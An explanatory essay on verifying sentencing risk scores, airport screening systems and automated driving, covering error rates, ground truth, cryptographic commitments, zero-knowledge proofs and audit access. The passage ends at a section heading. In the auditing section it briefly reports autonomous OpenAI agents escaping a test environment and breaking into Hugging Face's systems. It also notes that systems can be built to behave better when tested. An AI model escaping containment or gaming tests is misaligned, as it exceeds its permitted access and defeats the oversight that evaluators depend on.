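# Verifying algorithms used in sentencing, airport security and self-driving cars

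## What are these algorithms, and what would it mean to verify one?

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns information into a result. In courts, airports and cars, the information describes a person or a scene, and the result is a score, an alarm or braking. Some algorithms are short enough to work through on paper, while others run to millions of lines of software and include models fitted to huge collections of examples. Judges in many American states receive scores that estimate whether a convicted person will offend again. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that screens air passengers, uses software to help choose whom to search more closely. Algorithms also drive taxis that carry paying passengers in several American cities. Verifying such a system means gathering evidence on whether it works as its makers and users claim and whether it serves the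 people it is meant to serve.

### One typical system from each field

In most American states, a probation officer may write a presentence report between conviction and sentencing. It covers the crime and the defendant's record, family, work and health. *Supervising Sentencing* (O'Leary, 2024) describes it as often the judge's main source of information about the crime and the defendant. The report can include a reoffending score. Ohio's sentencing commission suggests including one but does not require it, according to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Presentence Investigation Report Guide* (2025).

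The score comes from the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS), a family of questionnaires for different stages of a criminal case. The version for people on probation has 35 items in seven areas, including criminal history, employment, drug use, friends and attitudes. Each item is worth zero to two points, and the Ohio Department of Rehabilitation and Correction's *Community Supervision Tool (CST)* lists possible totals of 0 to 49. For men, a total of 14 or less is low risk, 15 to 23 is moderate, 24 to 33 is high, and 34 or more is very high. The thresholds for high and very high risk are lower for women.

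The points came from a follow-up study, *The Creation and Validation of the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS)*. Latessa, Lemke and colleagues collected about 200 possible predictors on 678 people who had recently started probation, waited a year, and kept the items associated with a new arrest. Among the men, 9% of the low-risk group had a new arrest, against 34% of the moderate, 59% of the high and 70% of the very high. The judge receives a score and a risk label and decides what to do with them. Latessa warned that judges misread the label. He said in the University of Cincinnati's *Law.com* (2020) that a low score only means "you're in a group with a low percentage of failure".

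Other scores, including the commercial COMPAS and the federal prison system's PATTERN, use the same idea with different inputs. The information judges receive varies more. Pennsylvania's tool uses seven factors from official records, such as age, sex and prior convictions. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, when someone scores unusually low or high, the sentencing form carries only the note "Additional Information Recommended".

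Airports use several systems in sequence, the first of which runs before the passenger leaves home. Secure Flight, a TSA programme, compares passengers' names and dates of birth with government watch lists: the No Fly List, of people who may not board, and the Selectee List, of people whom officers must search more thoroughly. It sends the airline what TSA calls a boarding pass printing result, and the airline issues or withholds the pass. In 2010 TSA also began writing selection rules from intelligence reports. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, a rule might select passengers in a certain age range on flights from a certain country. These passengers need not be known or suspected terrorists. Officers pat them down and also either swab for explosives or search their bags, electronics and shoes by hand.

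At an airport checkpoint, a camera may photograph the traveller, and software compares the picture with the one on the passport or driving licence. The software scores how similar the two faces are and reports a match if the score passes a set threshold. An officer sees the result and can inspect the document by hand. The software in body and baggage scanners analyses shapes and materials. It marks a spot on an outline of a human figure, or draws a box around something in a bag, and an officer searches there.

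An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, without human supervision. Those conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, are called its operational design domain. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, divides the work into perception (detecting what is around the vehicle), path planning (choosing a course) and control (steering and braking to follow it). The regulator counts Levels 3 to 5 of the industry's automation scale as ADS. A person must be ready to take the wheel on request at Level 3, but not at Level 4 within the design domain. The system produces a stream of steering and braking commands, which the vehicle carries out without a person in between. A judge has days to question a score and a checkpoint officer has perhaps a minute to question an alarm, but a passenger in a driverless taxi has no chance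 to question a command, so nearly all the checking has to happen before or after the trip.

### Three claims that can fail separately

Anyone who vouches for one of these systems makes three claims, usually in one breath.

One is that the system ran as specified. Suppose a programming error makes a county's scoring software give two points for every question left blank. Even if the tool is well designed and the county has sound reasons for using it, a man whose true total is 20 but whose officer skipped three questions goes before the judge with 26 points and the label "high". Engineers use "verification" in a narrow sense to mean checking that a system meets its specification. People can also depart from a specification. *The Indiana Risk Assessment System and Youth Assessment System* (D'Amato, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study of how consistently staff scored Indiana's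 system, which is closely related to Ohio's. On four of the five areas in the prison intake questionnaire, agreement between raters was poor or only low to moderate. If two raters give the same prisoner different points, at least one of them has strayed from the scoring guide, or the guide is too vague to follow.

Another claim is that the system, as specified, performs well. Validation checks whether a system that meets its specification also does the job people need it for. A body scanner that sounds an alarm for every metal object longer than a finger, as its specification requires, would fail validation if it missed a plastic explosive. The word has a looser meaning in criminal justice. Ohio law calls for a "validated" tool, which in practice means that some study found more reoffending among people with higher scores. That is a weaker assurance than most people would take from the word.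 A tool validated in one study may also predict poorly later or for other people. When D'Amato and colleagues re-examined Indiana's tools after about a decade of use, one of the six for adults, the Static Tool, predicted new convictions no better than chance, although in a sample of only 315.

The remaining claim is that the goal and the trade-offs are the right ones. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis runs exactly as specified and hits fewer people than human drivers do. Its operator has set the cars to stop in the lane whenever the software cannot classify an object, and several times a week a stopped car holds up an ambulance. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the tests measured what the operator intended. More testing cannot settle whether the city should accept this trade-off, which is a decision for the people who live there.

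A system is sound if the first two claims hold, meaning it does what its makers and users claim, with known error rates, under the conditions in which it is actually used. The third claim concerns the public interest, which a system serves when the affected public has good reason to accept its goal, its balance of errors and its effects. In ordinary speech, "verifying an algorithm" covers all three claims, which is much more than engineers mean by it.

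### Counting the errors

In the Indiana study, D'Amato and colleagues followed 23,147 people whom officers had scored with the state's community supervision questionnaire, and checked whether prosecutors filed a new criminal case against them within three years. The table illustrates validation with their results, scaled to 1,000 people, and counts anyone labeled "high" or "very high" as flagged.

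| | New case filed | No new case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 116 | 177 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 527 | 707 |
| Total | 296 | 704 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is how common the outcome is in the whole group, 296 in 1,000, or about 30%. The 177 people in the top row who had no new case are false positives, and the *false positive rate* is their share of everyone without a new case, 177 out of 704, or 25%. The 180 people who had a new case but no flag are false negatives, and the *false negative rate* is their share of everyone with a new case, 180 out of 296, or 61%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who had a new case, 116 out of 293, or 40%.

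The choice of denominator matters, and officials have argued over it. When Pennsylvania was designing its tool, a team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University objected that 48% of the people it rated high risk did not reoffend. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) answered that, of the people who did reoffend, the tool had rated 77% as high risk. Both figures are correct and come from the same table of 45,852 people. The students' figure is more relevant to a defendant with a high score, because it describes people rated high risk, while the commission's is more relevant to someone who mainly fears missing people who will reoffend.

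Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If Indiana also flagged the moderate group, it would miss only 74 of the 296 people with new cases, and the false negative rate would fall from 61% to 25%. But it would also flag 420 people with no new case, and the false positive rate would rise from 25% to 60%. Both versions use the same questionnaire on the same people. Which version is better depends on how bad it is to treat a harmless person as dangerous, compared with treating a dangerous person as harmless, so judging whether the algorithm is sound partly means judging what is in the public interest.

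Because cut-offs can be moved, researchers like to use a measure that doesn't depend on them. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Indiana risk levels had an AUC of 0.60 for new cases. D'Amato and colleagues place this within the accepted standard for the industry, although it is much closer to 0.5 than to 1.

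AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people, so checking whether its stated chances are right requires a second measure, *calibration*. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk will turn out to have the outcome. This is easy to check for the score used by Oregon's corrections system, because it is a percentage. An example from the State of Oregon shows a person with a 39% chance of a new felony conviction within three years. If the score is well calibrated, about 39 in every 100 people with that figure will be convicted of a new felony in that time. A well-calibrated tool can still fail at ranking. A tool that gave everyone in Indiana a risk of 30% would be well calibrated for the group as a whole, but it could not distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

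A risk label can be checked for calibration only if it is tied to a rate. In the original Ohio sample, 59% of men labeled "high risk" were rearrested within one year. In Indiana, 39% of people with that label had a new case within three years. The outcomes and populations differ, so the gap is weak evidence about which tool is better, but a judge who reads only the word "high" can't tell which of these rates it stands for.

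The same terms apply in the other fields. A scanner alarm set off by a hip replacement is a false positive, and so is a driverless car braking hard for a plastic bag. The car's software failing to detect a pedestrian is a false negative. Base rates differ enormously between the fields, though. Attackers are so rare that almost every airport alarm is false, however good the equipment is.

### Who finds out what really happened

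To fill in that table, somebody needed the scores and also had to find out what each person went on to do. The real outcome against which people judge a prediction is called the ground truth. The three fields differ more in their ground truth than in their software, and that difference determines which checks are possible.

Records of reoffending are late and incomplete. Pennsylvania counts a rearrest if it happens within three years and leads to a conviction, but leaves out charges in other states and in federal court. According to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology*, the state's sentencing commission built its tool using data on 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, but the tool did not take effect until July 2020.

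An arrest is also a poor stand-in for a crime. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and police arrest people who have done nothing, so an arrest record reflects policing as well as conduct, as The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* points out. Latessa and colleagues chose arrests partly because convictions take longer than their one-year follow-up allowed. The choice affects the results. In Indiana, the correlation between criminal history and reoffending was 0.07 when the researchers counted new convictions and 0.14 when they counted new cases. A person in prison also cannot be rearrested on the street, so after a harsh sentence, researchers cannot observe whether the score was right. They can still do a follow-up study by matching thousands of old scores to court records, but the answer will be years old and will concern recorded crime.

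Crashes are much easier to observe. A collision leaves damage, and often a police report and an insurance claim, and investigators can begin work the same day. Anyone with trustworthy counts of crashes and miles can compare a driverless fleet with human drivers within months, at least for minor collisions. But American roads see roughly one death for every 100 million miles of driving, so even a long record without a fatal crash is weak evidence of safety. To test for rare events, testers have to stage the danger on a closed course or simulate it. A simulator needs its own validation, because its results apply to real streets only if the simulation resembles them. NHTSA is researching both kinds of testing and is also working on independent "ground-truth trip recorders" for cars and trucks.

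Airport selection rules are hard to verify because attacks hardly ever occur. If a rule picks 10,000 passengers and none of them is an attacker, the rule may be useless, or it may be good and no attacker flew that month. The passengers it did not pick provide no more evidence, because an attacker who changed his mind looks like everybody else. GAO suggested that TSA analyse what officers found when they searched the selected passengers, and HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that officials would first have to work out a suitable comparison group. A count of forbidden items in selected passengers' bags means little until officers also search similar passengers whom the rules did not pick.

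The checkpoint machines are easier to test than the selection rules, because testers can set up cases where they already know the right answer, such as whose face is in each photograph or which bag holds the dummy bomb. Such tests can measure error rates for the photographs and dummies the testers chose, but not for bags packed by an attacker who has studied the scanner to evade it.

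## What can an outsider check, and with how much access?

A passenger pulled aside at an airport sees only her own result. A tester with more access could submit thousands of invented passengers to the screening system and see which ones it selects for a search. An inspector with full access could read the code, the selection rules and the watch list. More access usually allows stronger checks. But if the agency plans for checking from the start, even the passenger can confirm that nobody picked her arbitrarily, which the inspector could not learn from the code.

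### A search lottery that passengers can check

In *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2012 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten called an algorithm transparent if the public knows the rule, and accountable if the public can check that officials followed it in a particular case. When the rule is public and involves neither chance nor secret inputs, anyone can check a result by applying the rule again. For example, a man with a copy of his Ohio questionnaire can add up his own points. Airport screening is harder to check because it involves both chance and secrecy.

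Felten's worked example came a day later, also in Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*. It concerns a simplified checkpoint that searches 5% of passengers at random. The search has to come as a surprise, so the agency cannot publish its picks in advance. With small invented numbers, a day at the checkpoint goes like this:

1. Before the checkpoint opens, the agency picks a secret number R, say 13, and publishes a *commitment* to it, which works like a sealed envelope in public view.
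2. Officials roll a 20-sided die in front of the public. It lands on 9, and this number is Q.
3. The agency adds the two to get the day's key, K = R + Q = 22. Outsiders know Q but not R, so they cannot work out K.
4. A passenger with the identity number 4,718 arrives. The agency puts K and her number into a selection function that everybody knows. A very simple one would add the two and select her if the sum is a multiple of 20, which is true of one number in 20, or 5%. Since 22 + 4,718 = 4,740 = 20 × 237, an officer searches her. Passenger 4,719 walks through.
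5. At the end of the day the agency opens the commitment. The passenger sees that R was 13, adds the 9 and repeats the calculation. If her answer differs from the one she got at the checkpoint, the agency cheated, and anybody who sees a record of that first answer can confirm it.

To make a digital commitment, the agency runs R and a long random string through a one-way function and publishes the short result. Nobody can work backwards from the result to R, and the agency cannot find a different number that produces the same result. Without the random string, an outsider could try every likely value of R until one matched.

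The agency has to commit to R before the die roll. Otherwise, an official with a grudge against passenger 4,718 could see the 9 and then choose 13 to have her searched. When he has to choose R first, her chance of being searched stays at one in 20 whatever he chooses. A real system would need a better selection function, because with this one, anyone who sees a single search can work out every other number due for a search that day. Felten's design uses a cryptographic function whose picks look random to anyone without the key.

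Readers of the post pointed out that the function gives the same answer for the same person all day, so a smuggler could walk through empty-handed and, if nobody searched him, come back with contraband. Felten suggested always searching people on their second pass, or adding the time of day to the calculation. Another reader replied that officers could then search anyone by claiming he had been through before, or change a result by shifting the recorded time by a few seconds. Someone would therefore also have to be able to check whether the person had been through before, or when he was screened.

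Actual screening also relies on secret lists, such as the Selectee List. A reply beneath the post at Princeton CITP outlines how an agency could commit to such a list using a structure called a Merkle tree. For a list of eight names, the agency computes a short digital fingerprint of each name, mixed with a random string so that nobody can identify the name by guessing. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair, repeating this until the eight are reduced to four, then two, then one. It publishes only the last fingerprint, called the root. To prove that a woman is on the list, the agency gives her the three other fingerprints she needs to recompute the root from her own. She learns nothing about the other seven names, and the agency cannot alter any of them without changing the root. A list of a million names would need only about 20 fingerprints per proof. To prove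 that someone is absent, the agency needs a tree with a slot for every possible identifier, so that it can reveal one path and show that the slot is empty.

Felten wrote at Princeton CITP that more cryptography could let a passenger confirm that her search was proper without learning whether the list or the lottery had caused it. Repeated trips would still reveal whether she was on the list. If officers always search listed people, one trip without a search proves that a traveller is not on the list, while an unlisted traveller has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being searched on three trips out of three. The agency could make these inferences less certain by sometimes letting listed people through without a search, but it would then miss some of the people it most wants to search.

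These checks prove that the agency followed the rule and used the list it had committed to. A list made up entirely of the government's critics would pass them all, and so would a lottery that does nothing for security.

### Why publishing the code is neither enough nor always necessary

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article co-written by Felten, extended the idea to government decisions in general. The airport lottery has what they call *procedural regularity*, meaning that officials apply one announced rule to everybody and settle on it before they know whom it will affect. The usual demand at the time was for agencies to publish their source code, but Kroll and colleagues argued that this is neither sufficient nor necessary.

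Access to source code is not enough, partly because code is hard to read, even for experts. Heartbleed, a flaw that endangered most internet users, remained for two years in code that anyone could inspect, and commercial tools designed to find that class of error missed it. In machine learning, software derives its decision rule from data, so the code may show only how the software learns, not the rule itself. Even a reviewer who understands every line cannot tell from the code whether officials ran it. Kroll and colleagues report that officials in many American jurisdictions have used updated, uncertified software in voting machines instead of the certified version.

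Kroll and colleagues' main case is the lottery through which the State Department awards up to 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun the draw and get the same winners. A corrupt official could have repeated the draw until a friend won, and the published code would have looked the same. The department announced wrong results in the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management. Under their proposed redesign, the department would commit in advance to the code and the applications, and derive every random choice from a single number generated in a public ceremony. They admit that it would still be hard to prove that nobody had added invented applicants to the pool.

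The argument that publication is unnecessary relies on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. An agency would publish commitments to its decision rule, the facts of a case and the outcome. Commitments keep their contents secret but prevent the agency from changing them later. The agency would then prove that applying the rule to the facts gives the outcome. A defendant could confirm that the same formula had produced everyone's score without seeing the formula. If he challenged his score, a judge could order the agency to open the commitments, which would reveal the formula it had used.

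This argument is strongest where the software is complicated, random or legitimately secret. For a questionnaire scored with points, an outsider can do most of the checking once the rule is published. The outsider still needs to know whether the officer recorded the answers correctly, and cryptography cannot settle that. If a clerk enters someone else's conviction, the proof that the score follows from the entries is still valid. Kroll and colleagues also warn that designers have to build these tools in from the start, because nobody can add them to a badly designed system afterwards.

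### What it costs to prove something about a secret model

Proofs about large machine-learning models were once out of reach but are now possible. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so many claims about it take the form "this very long sum equals v". A method called *sumcheck*, which is simple enough to work through by hand, lets a checker test such a claim with little computation, without adding up the terms.

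Suppose the formula is h(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the prover claims that they add up to 9.

- The prover adds up over y only, leaving x open, and sends the result, 7x + 1. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 8, and sees that they make 9.
- The checker picks a random value for x, say 5, at which the line equals 36. The prover now sends the formula with x = 5, which is 10 + 16y. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 10 and 26, which make 36.
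- The checker picks a random y, say 4, which gives 74, and confirms that h(5, 4) is also 74.

A prover who claimed 10 instead of 9 would have to send a false line in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so when the checker picks x at random from an enormous range, the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value. The prover must then defend that value in the next round, and the checker catches the error at the last step. The method needs two rounds for four terms and only 30 for a billion. In a real proof, the model's weights (its internal numbers) are secret, so the checker cannot compute the last value alone. The prover supplies it from a commitment to the weights, and random masks keep the messages from leaking the weights.

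Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), but producing one takes far longer. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier prover, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (words or parts of words), about 1,560 times as long as the same machine had taken to generate them. They made proving up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the proof into linked parts and computing them in parallel.

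These proofs are rapidly getting faster. In Xia and colleagues' table, one system takes about 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. The newest entry, from the company Attestable, handles 53 tokens a second on a single processor for a model with 31 billion weights. That is about 20 times faster per token, although the hardware and security settings differ. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and described the cost for the most capable models as orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. Attestable's speed casts some doubt on that judgement.

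A proof about one answer doesn't show how the model treats groups of people. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a ceiling on the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. If a model flags 30% of one group and 22% of the other, the gap is eight percentage points. The ceiling is computed from the model's secret weights and two kinds of population statistics: how far the groups' averages differ on each input, and how far individuals stray from their own group's average. A zero-knowledge proof establishes that the model's owner computed the ceiling correctly, without running the model on anyone. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million weights. One version of the alternative, proving the model's answers on thousands of test cases, would take an estimated 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a network with only 62,000 weights.

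If the upper bound on the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions is low, the gap is guaranteed to be small in any population that fits the statistics used to calculate the bound. A high bound doesn't show whether the gap is large, because the real gap could be much smaller. Equal rates are also only one definition of fairness, and a model that predicts badly can meet it.

The computation required should not keep such proofs out of the courtroom, since a risk score takes very little arithmetic compared with a language model. Driverless cars are harder, because a prover that runs a thousand times slower than the model cannot keep up with traffic. After a crash, though, a company could prove what its committed software would have done with a few seconds of recorded sensor data. Investigators would still need some other assurance that the recording was genuine.

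A less demanding option for public bodies is trusted hardware, where a chip runs the software in a sealed area and signs a statement identifying what it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends this for decisions on public grants until proofs become practical for large language models. People then have to trust the chipmaker, and somebody must keep a record of approved software to compare with the chip's statement. The paper recommends an independent custodian, such as a regulator, because an agency that kept the record itself would be vouching for itself.

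### Testing from outside

An outsider can't learn from any of these proofs how a system would treat somebody else. For that, she needs *black-box access*, which lets her submit inputs and see the outputs but nothing more. Most people don't have even this much access. It is valuable because she can choose the inputs, whereas she may learn very little from watching real decisions. A post on the law blog Balkinization summarizing the Kroll article gives the example of a credit application that states the applicant's gender. She can't tell from a list of applications and decisions whether gender played a part in any one decision. But if she submits the same application twice, changing only the gender, and the decision changes, she has shown that gender mattered in that case, provided the system involves no chance.

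Researchers used paired tests like this long before they began auditing algorithms. Kroll and colleagues describe a 1991 study in which testers used the same negotiating strategy to bargain for new cars, and women and minorities got worse prices than white men. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. This access provides evidence about the actual system rather than a description of it, and it works regardless of the system's internal design.

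The main limit is the number of possible inputs, but knowing something about how a system works can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If each of the 35 items on Ohio's probation questionnaire had only two possible answers, there would be 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) possible answer sheets. An auditor who knew that the score was a plain sum would need just 36 of them: one with every answer at its lowest value, and 35 that each change one answer. Without that knowledge, she could test a million sheets and still not rule out a special rule for a combination she never tried.

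A black-box test can also fail because the system behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. A driverless car could similarly be programmed to perform better on a known test course than on other roads.

Black-box testing works well for questions about averages if the auditor has enough cases. Suppose a tool flags about a quarter of people, and she wants to compare the rates for two groups. With 100 randomly chosen cases from each group, the margin of error on the gap is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, which would hide most real differences. With 10,000 from each, it is about 1.2 points. However, she can't learn from queries alone whether the tool's flags were correct, and the records that would show this usually belong to the agency she is auditing.

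### What an auditor gains from seeing inside

With *white-box access*, an auditor can also inspect the code, the model, the data and the documents. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for access to the model itself, and calls access to the training data, documents and internal test results "outside-the-box" access.

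It also argues that access to a system's internals makes failures easier to find. A tester who can only query an image-recognition system has to guess which pictures might fool it. If she has access to the model itself, she can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the result, and use those calculations to make a picture that fools it. She can also examine the parts of a system separately. If a driverless car brakes too late for a pedestrian, this can show whether the perception software missed the pedestrian or the planning software chose the wrong response. Documents help her decide what to test. If she learns from them that a face matcher was trained on an unrepresentative set of people, she knows whose faces to test first.

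Casper and colleagues also point out that queries can prove a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of them can prove that there isn't one. An auditor who understood the system's internal calculations might be able to show that a certain failure cannot occur. So far, researchers have thoroughly analyzed only networks that do simple tasks in this way, not a car's driving software.

Companies tend to see less need for access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, suggest that both sides are partly right and that the access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is trying to find.

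Researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers that treated two groups unequally to varying degrees. They then trained a second network, acting as the auditor, to estimate the size of each classifier's gap from 4 to 100 queries, sometimes with access to the classifier's internals. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than internal access did. In another experiment, with 1,500 classifiers, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or a substitute, and internal access was decisive. The classifiers were tiny, and those in the fairness experiment had only five inputs and artificial data, so the exact trade-offs can't be assumed to hold for a commercial risk score. The pattern still makes sense, because an auditor can detect group differences from a tool's outputs if the vendor reports them honestly, but has to examine the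 tool itself to check whether the reported outputs are real.

Auditors rarely choose their own level of access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a regulator who arrives after an incident can typically examine only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and needs the owner's cooperation for anything more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that access to the most capable AI models is at the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

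Vendors often refuse access, citing trade secrecy, as the maker of COMPAS did in the Loomis case, but inspectors in other fields routinely handle secrets. Financial auditors work under confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI, including secure rooms on the developer's premises and remote connections that let an auditor test a model without copying it.

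### Should high-stakes models be readable in the first place?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks agencies could avoid much of this effort. In 2019 she argued that for high-stakes decisions they should stop using black boxes with explanations attached and instead use *interpretable* models, whose workings a person can follow in full, such as a short list of rules or a points table.

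She criticizes the common practice of explaining a complicated model with a simpler one that imitates it. If the imitation matched the original in every case, the agency could use it instead. An imitation that matches 90% of the time misdescribes the decision for one defendant in ten, and those defendants have no way of knowing it. Even when the two models agree, they may use different factors. The imitation might use race, for example, where the original used age and criminal record, which are correlated with race. Casper and colleagues likewise find that explanations built from black-box access often misidentify what caused a decision, and they add that a party under audit can exploit such methods to make a harmful decision look acceptable.

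Rudin denies that black boxes predict better than interpretable models, the obvious defence of using them, when each input has a clear meaning, such as age or number of convictions. The record of simple risk scores gives her some support. Citing Rudin, Busuioc (2020) argues in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that public bodies should prefer interpretable models, because officials have a duty to explain their decisions to citizens and cannot explain what they do not understand.

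One reply is that the argument covers only some systems. Body scanners and driverless cars take in millions of measurements that mean nothing individually, and nobody has a points table that can detect a pedestrian from them. At the airport, a selection rule that passengers could read would be just as useful to an attacker, so only inspectors could be allowed to read it. Another reply is that a readable model can still be poor, as Indiana's Static Tool was.

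Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), though not responding directly to Rudin, argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that many faults lie outside the model, in the purpose for which an agency bought it, the assumptions behind it or the way staff use it. They also doubt that ordinary people should have to understand the models used to judge them. Drawing on how English courts review official decisions, they want agencies to keep records of the whole process, from commissioning and training data to what an official did with each result. Such records are often missing simply because nobody thought to keep them.

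For sentencing, these replies add to Rudin's case without refuting it. The inputs are few and meaningful, a prison term may depend on the result, and no attacker is studying the form. A readable scoring sheet would show the man with 26 points in the earlier example that six of them came from questions his officer had left blank. He would need a record of the interview to find out why the officer left them blank.

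## How well do sentencing risk scores predict reoffending?

A scoring sheet that anybody can read may still predict badly. To measure how well it predicts, researchers have to score people and then track whether they reoffend. The better-studied American tools usually have an AUC between about 0.65 and 0.78, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

### From old case files to a points table

PATTERN, the tool used in US federal prisons, is a good worked example because the government publishes its whole points table. It affects the credits that prisoners can use to leave prison early, not the length of the sentence a judge imposes. But designers build sentencing scores in much the same way.

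The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes how the tool was built. The institute, the Justice Department's research arm, hired three researchers in April 2019. They took 149,269 people who had left federal prison between the fiscal years 2009 and 2013, and recorded which of them were arrested again or returned to federal prison within three years. They used boosted regression, which builds up a prediction through many small corrections, to choose the facts that helped predict these outcomes and give each one a weight. They then converted the weights into whole points. For example, age has six bands, numbered from 0 for people over 60 to 5 for those under 26. Its weight on the men's general scale was 0.07, so each step up adds seven points, and men under 26 get 35.

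The last step is setting the cut-offs. On the current version of that scale, a man with 5 points or fewer is minimum risk, 6 to 39 is low, 40 to 54 is medium, and 55 or more is high. A 29-year-old serving time for a nonviolent offence, with a mid-range criminal record, a high school diploma, an untreated drug problem and no trouble in prison, would be medium risk with 42 points. He gets 28 points for his age and 16 for his record, and loses 2 for the diploma. On his 30th birthday, his total drops to 35 and he becomes low risk. Finishing two of the prison courses that count would also have made him low risk, by taking off 6 points. Age and criminal record together account for up to 75 of the 109 points a man can get.

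A risk score looks more accurate than it is when tested on the people used to build it. Ohio's designers tried about 200 predictors, and about ten of those would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance even if none were related to reoffending. Such chance associations disappear in a fresh sample, so PATTERN's builders set aside another 73,701 people, released in 2014 and 2015, and tested the finished scales on them.

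Those people still came from the same prisons and the same record system. Another state is a harder test, because its police may arrest people at different rates, its prosecutors may file charges more readily, and its staff may ask the questions differently. An agency that adopts a tool from elsewhere has to repeat the follow-up locally to find out how well the tool works there. Indiana did this after about a decade of use.

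### COMPAS against untrained people

COMPAS, sold by Equivant (formerly Northpointe), has a secret formula and a much longer questionnaire, with 137 items in the full version. Staff take some answers from criminal records and get others by asking the defendant about friends, housing, school, work and attitudes. Race is not one of the items. COMPAS gives defendants one score from 1 to 10 for reoffending in general and another for violence.

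Each number is a rank within a comparison group, not a probability. A 7 means that the person scored higher than about 60% of that group. The company's guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, past violence, past failures to comply with supervision, and problems with education and work, but it doesn't give the weights. A 2009 validation co-written by Tim Brennan, one of the company's founders, covered 2,328 cases and reported AUCs from 0.66 to 0.80, depending on the group and the outcome.

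In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, computer scientists at Dartmouth College, examined whether risk scores predict reoffending better than common sense does. They used records on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained for its own study of COMPAS and race. They picked 1,000 defendants at random and described each in a few lines, giving sex, age, current charge and previous offences. Each of 400 people recruited online read 50 descriptions, guessed whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years, and learned the right answer after every guess.

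Individual participants were right about 62% of the time. COMPAS was right for 65.2% of the same defendants, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of arrest. When Dressel and Farid took the majority view of the 20 people who had read each description, accuracy rose to 67%. They also fitted a simple statistical model using only age and the number of previous convictions, which was right for 66.8% of the full set of defendants, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. About 45% of the defendants had a new arrest, so always answering "no" would have been right about 55% of the time.

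Equivant replied that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs for treatment and supervision, and that the risk score uses only six inputs. It took the findings as further evidence that COMPAS predicts as well as the field expects. Researchers including Edward Latessa, who led the work on Ohio's tools, pointed out that a judge decides alone rather than by a vote of 20 people, and that single participants did worse than COMPAS.

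In the most informative reply, *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the original study and got nearly the same result. They then made the task more like a judge's, either by no longer telling participants the answer after each guess or by giving them fuller case descriptions. With either change, participants were less accurate than the algorithms. When predicting arrests for violence without feedback, they were right about 60% of the time and COMPAS about 89%. This gap exaggerates COMPAS's advantage, because few defendants had such an arrest and predicting "no" for everyone would also have been accurate. Participants did badly because they greatly overestimated how common these arrests were and had no feedback to correct them.

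So the claim that untrained people match the algorithm holds only under favourable conditions. The result for the two-feature model still stands, since none of the replies showed that the longer questionnaire or the secret formula made COMPAS more accurate in Broward County. Cynthia Rudin, who argues for readable models, has made the same point with a list of three rules that is about as accurate on the same data. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

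### What a second team found in PATTERN

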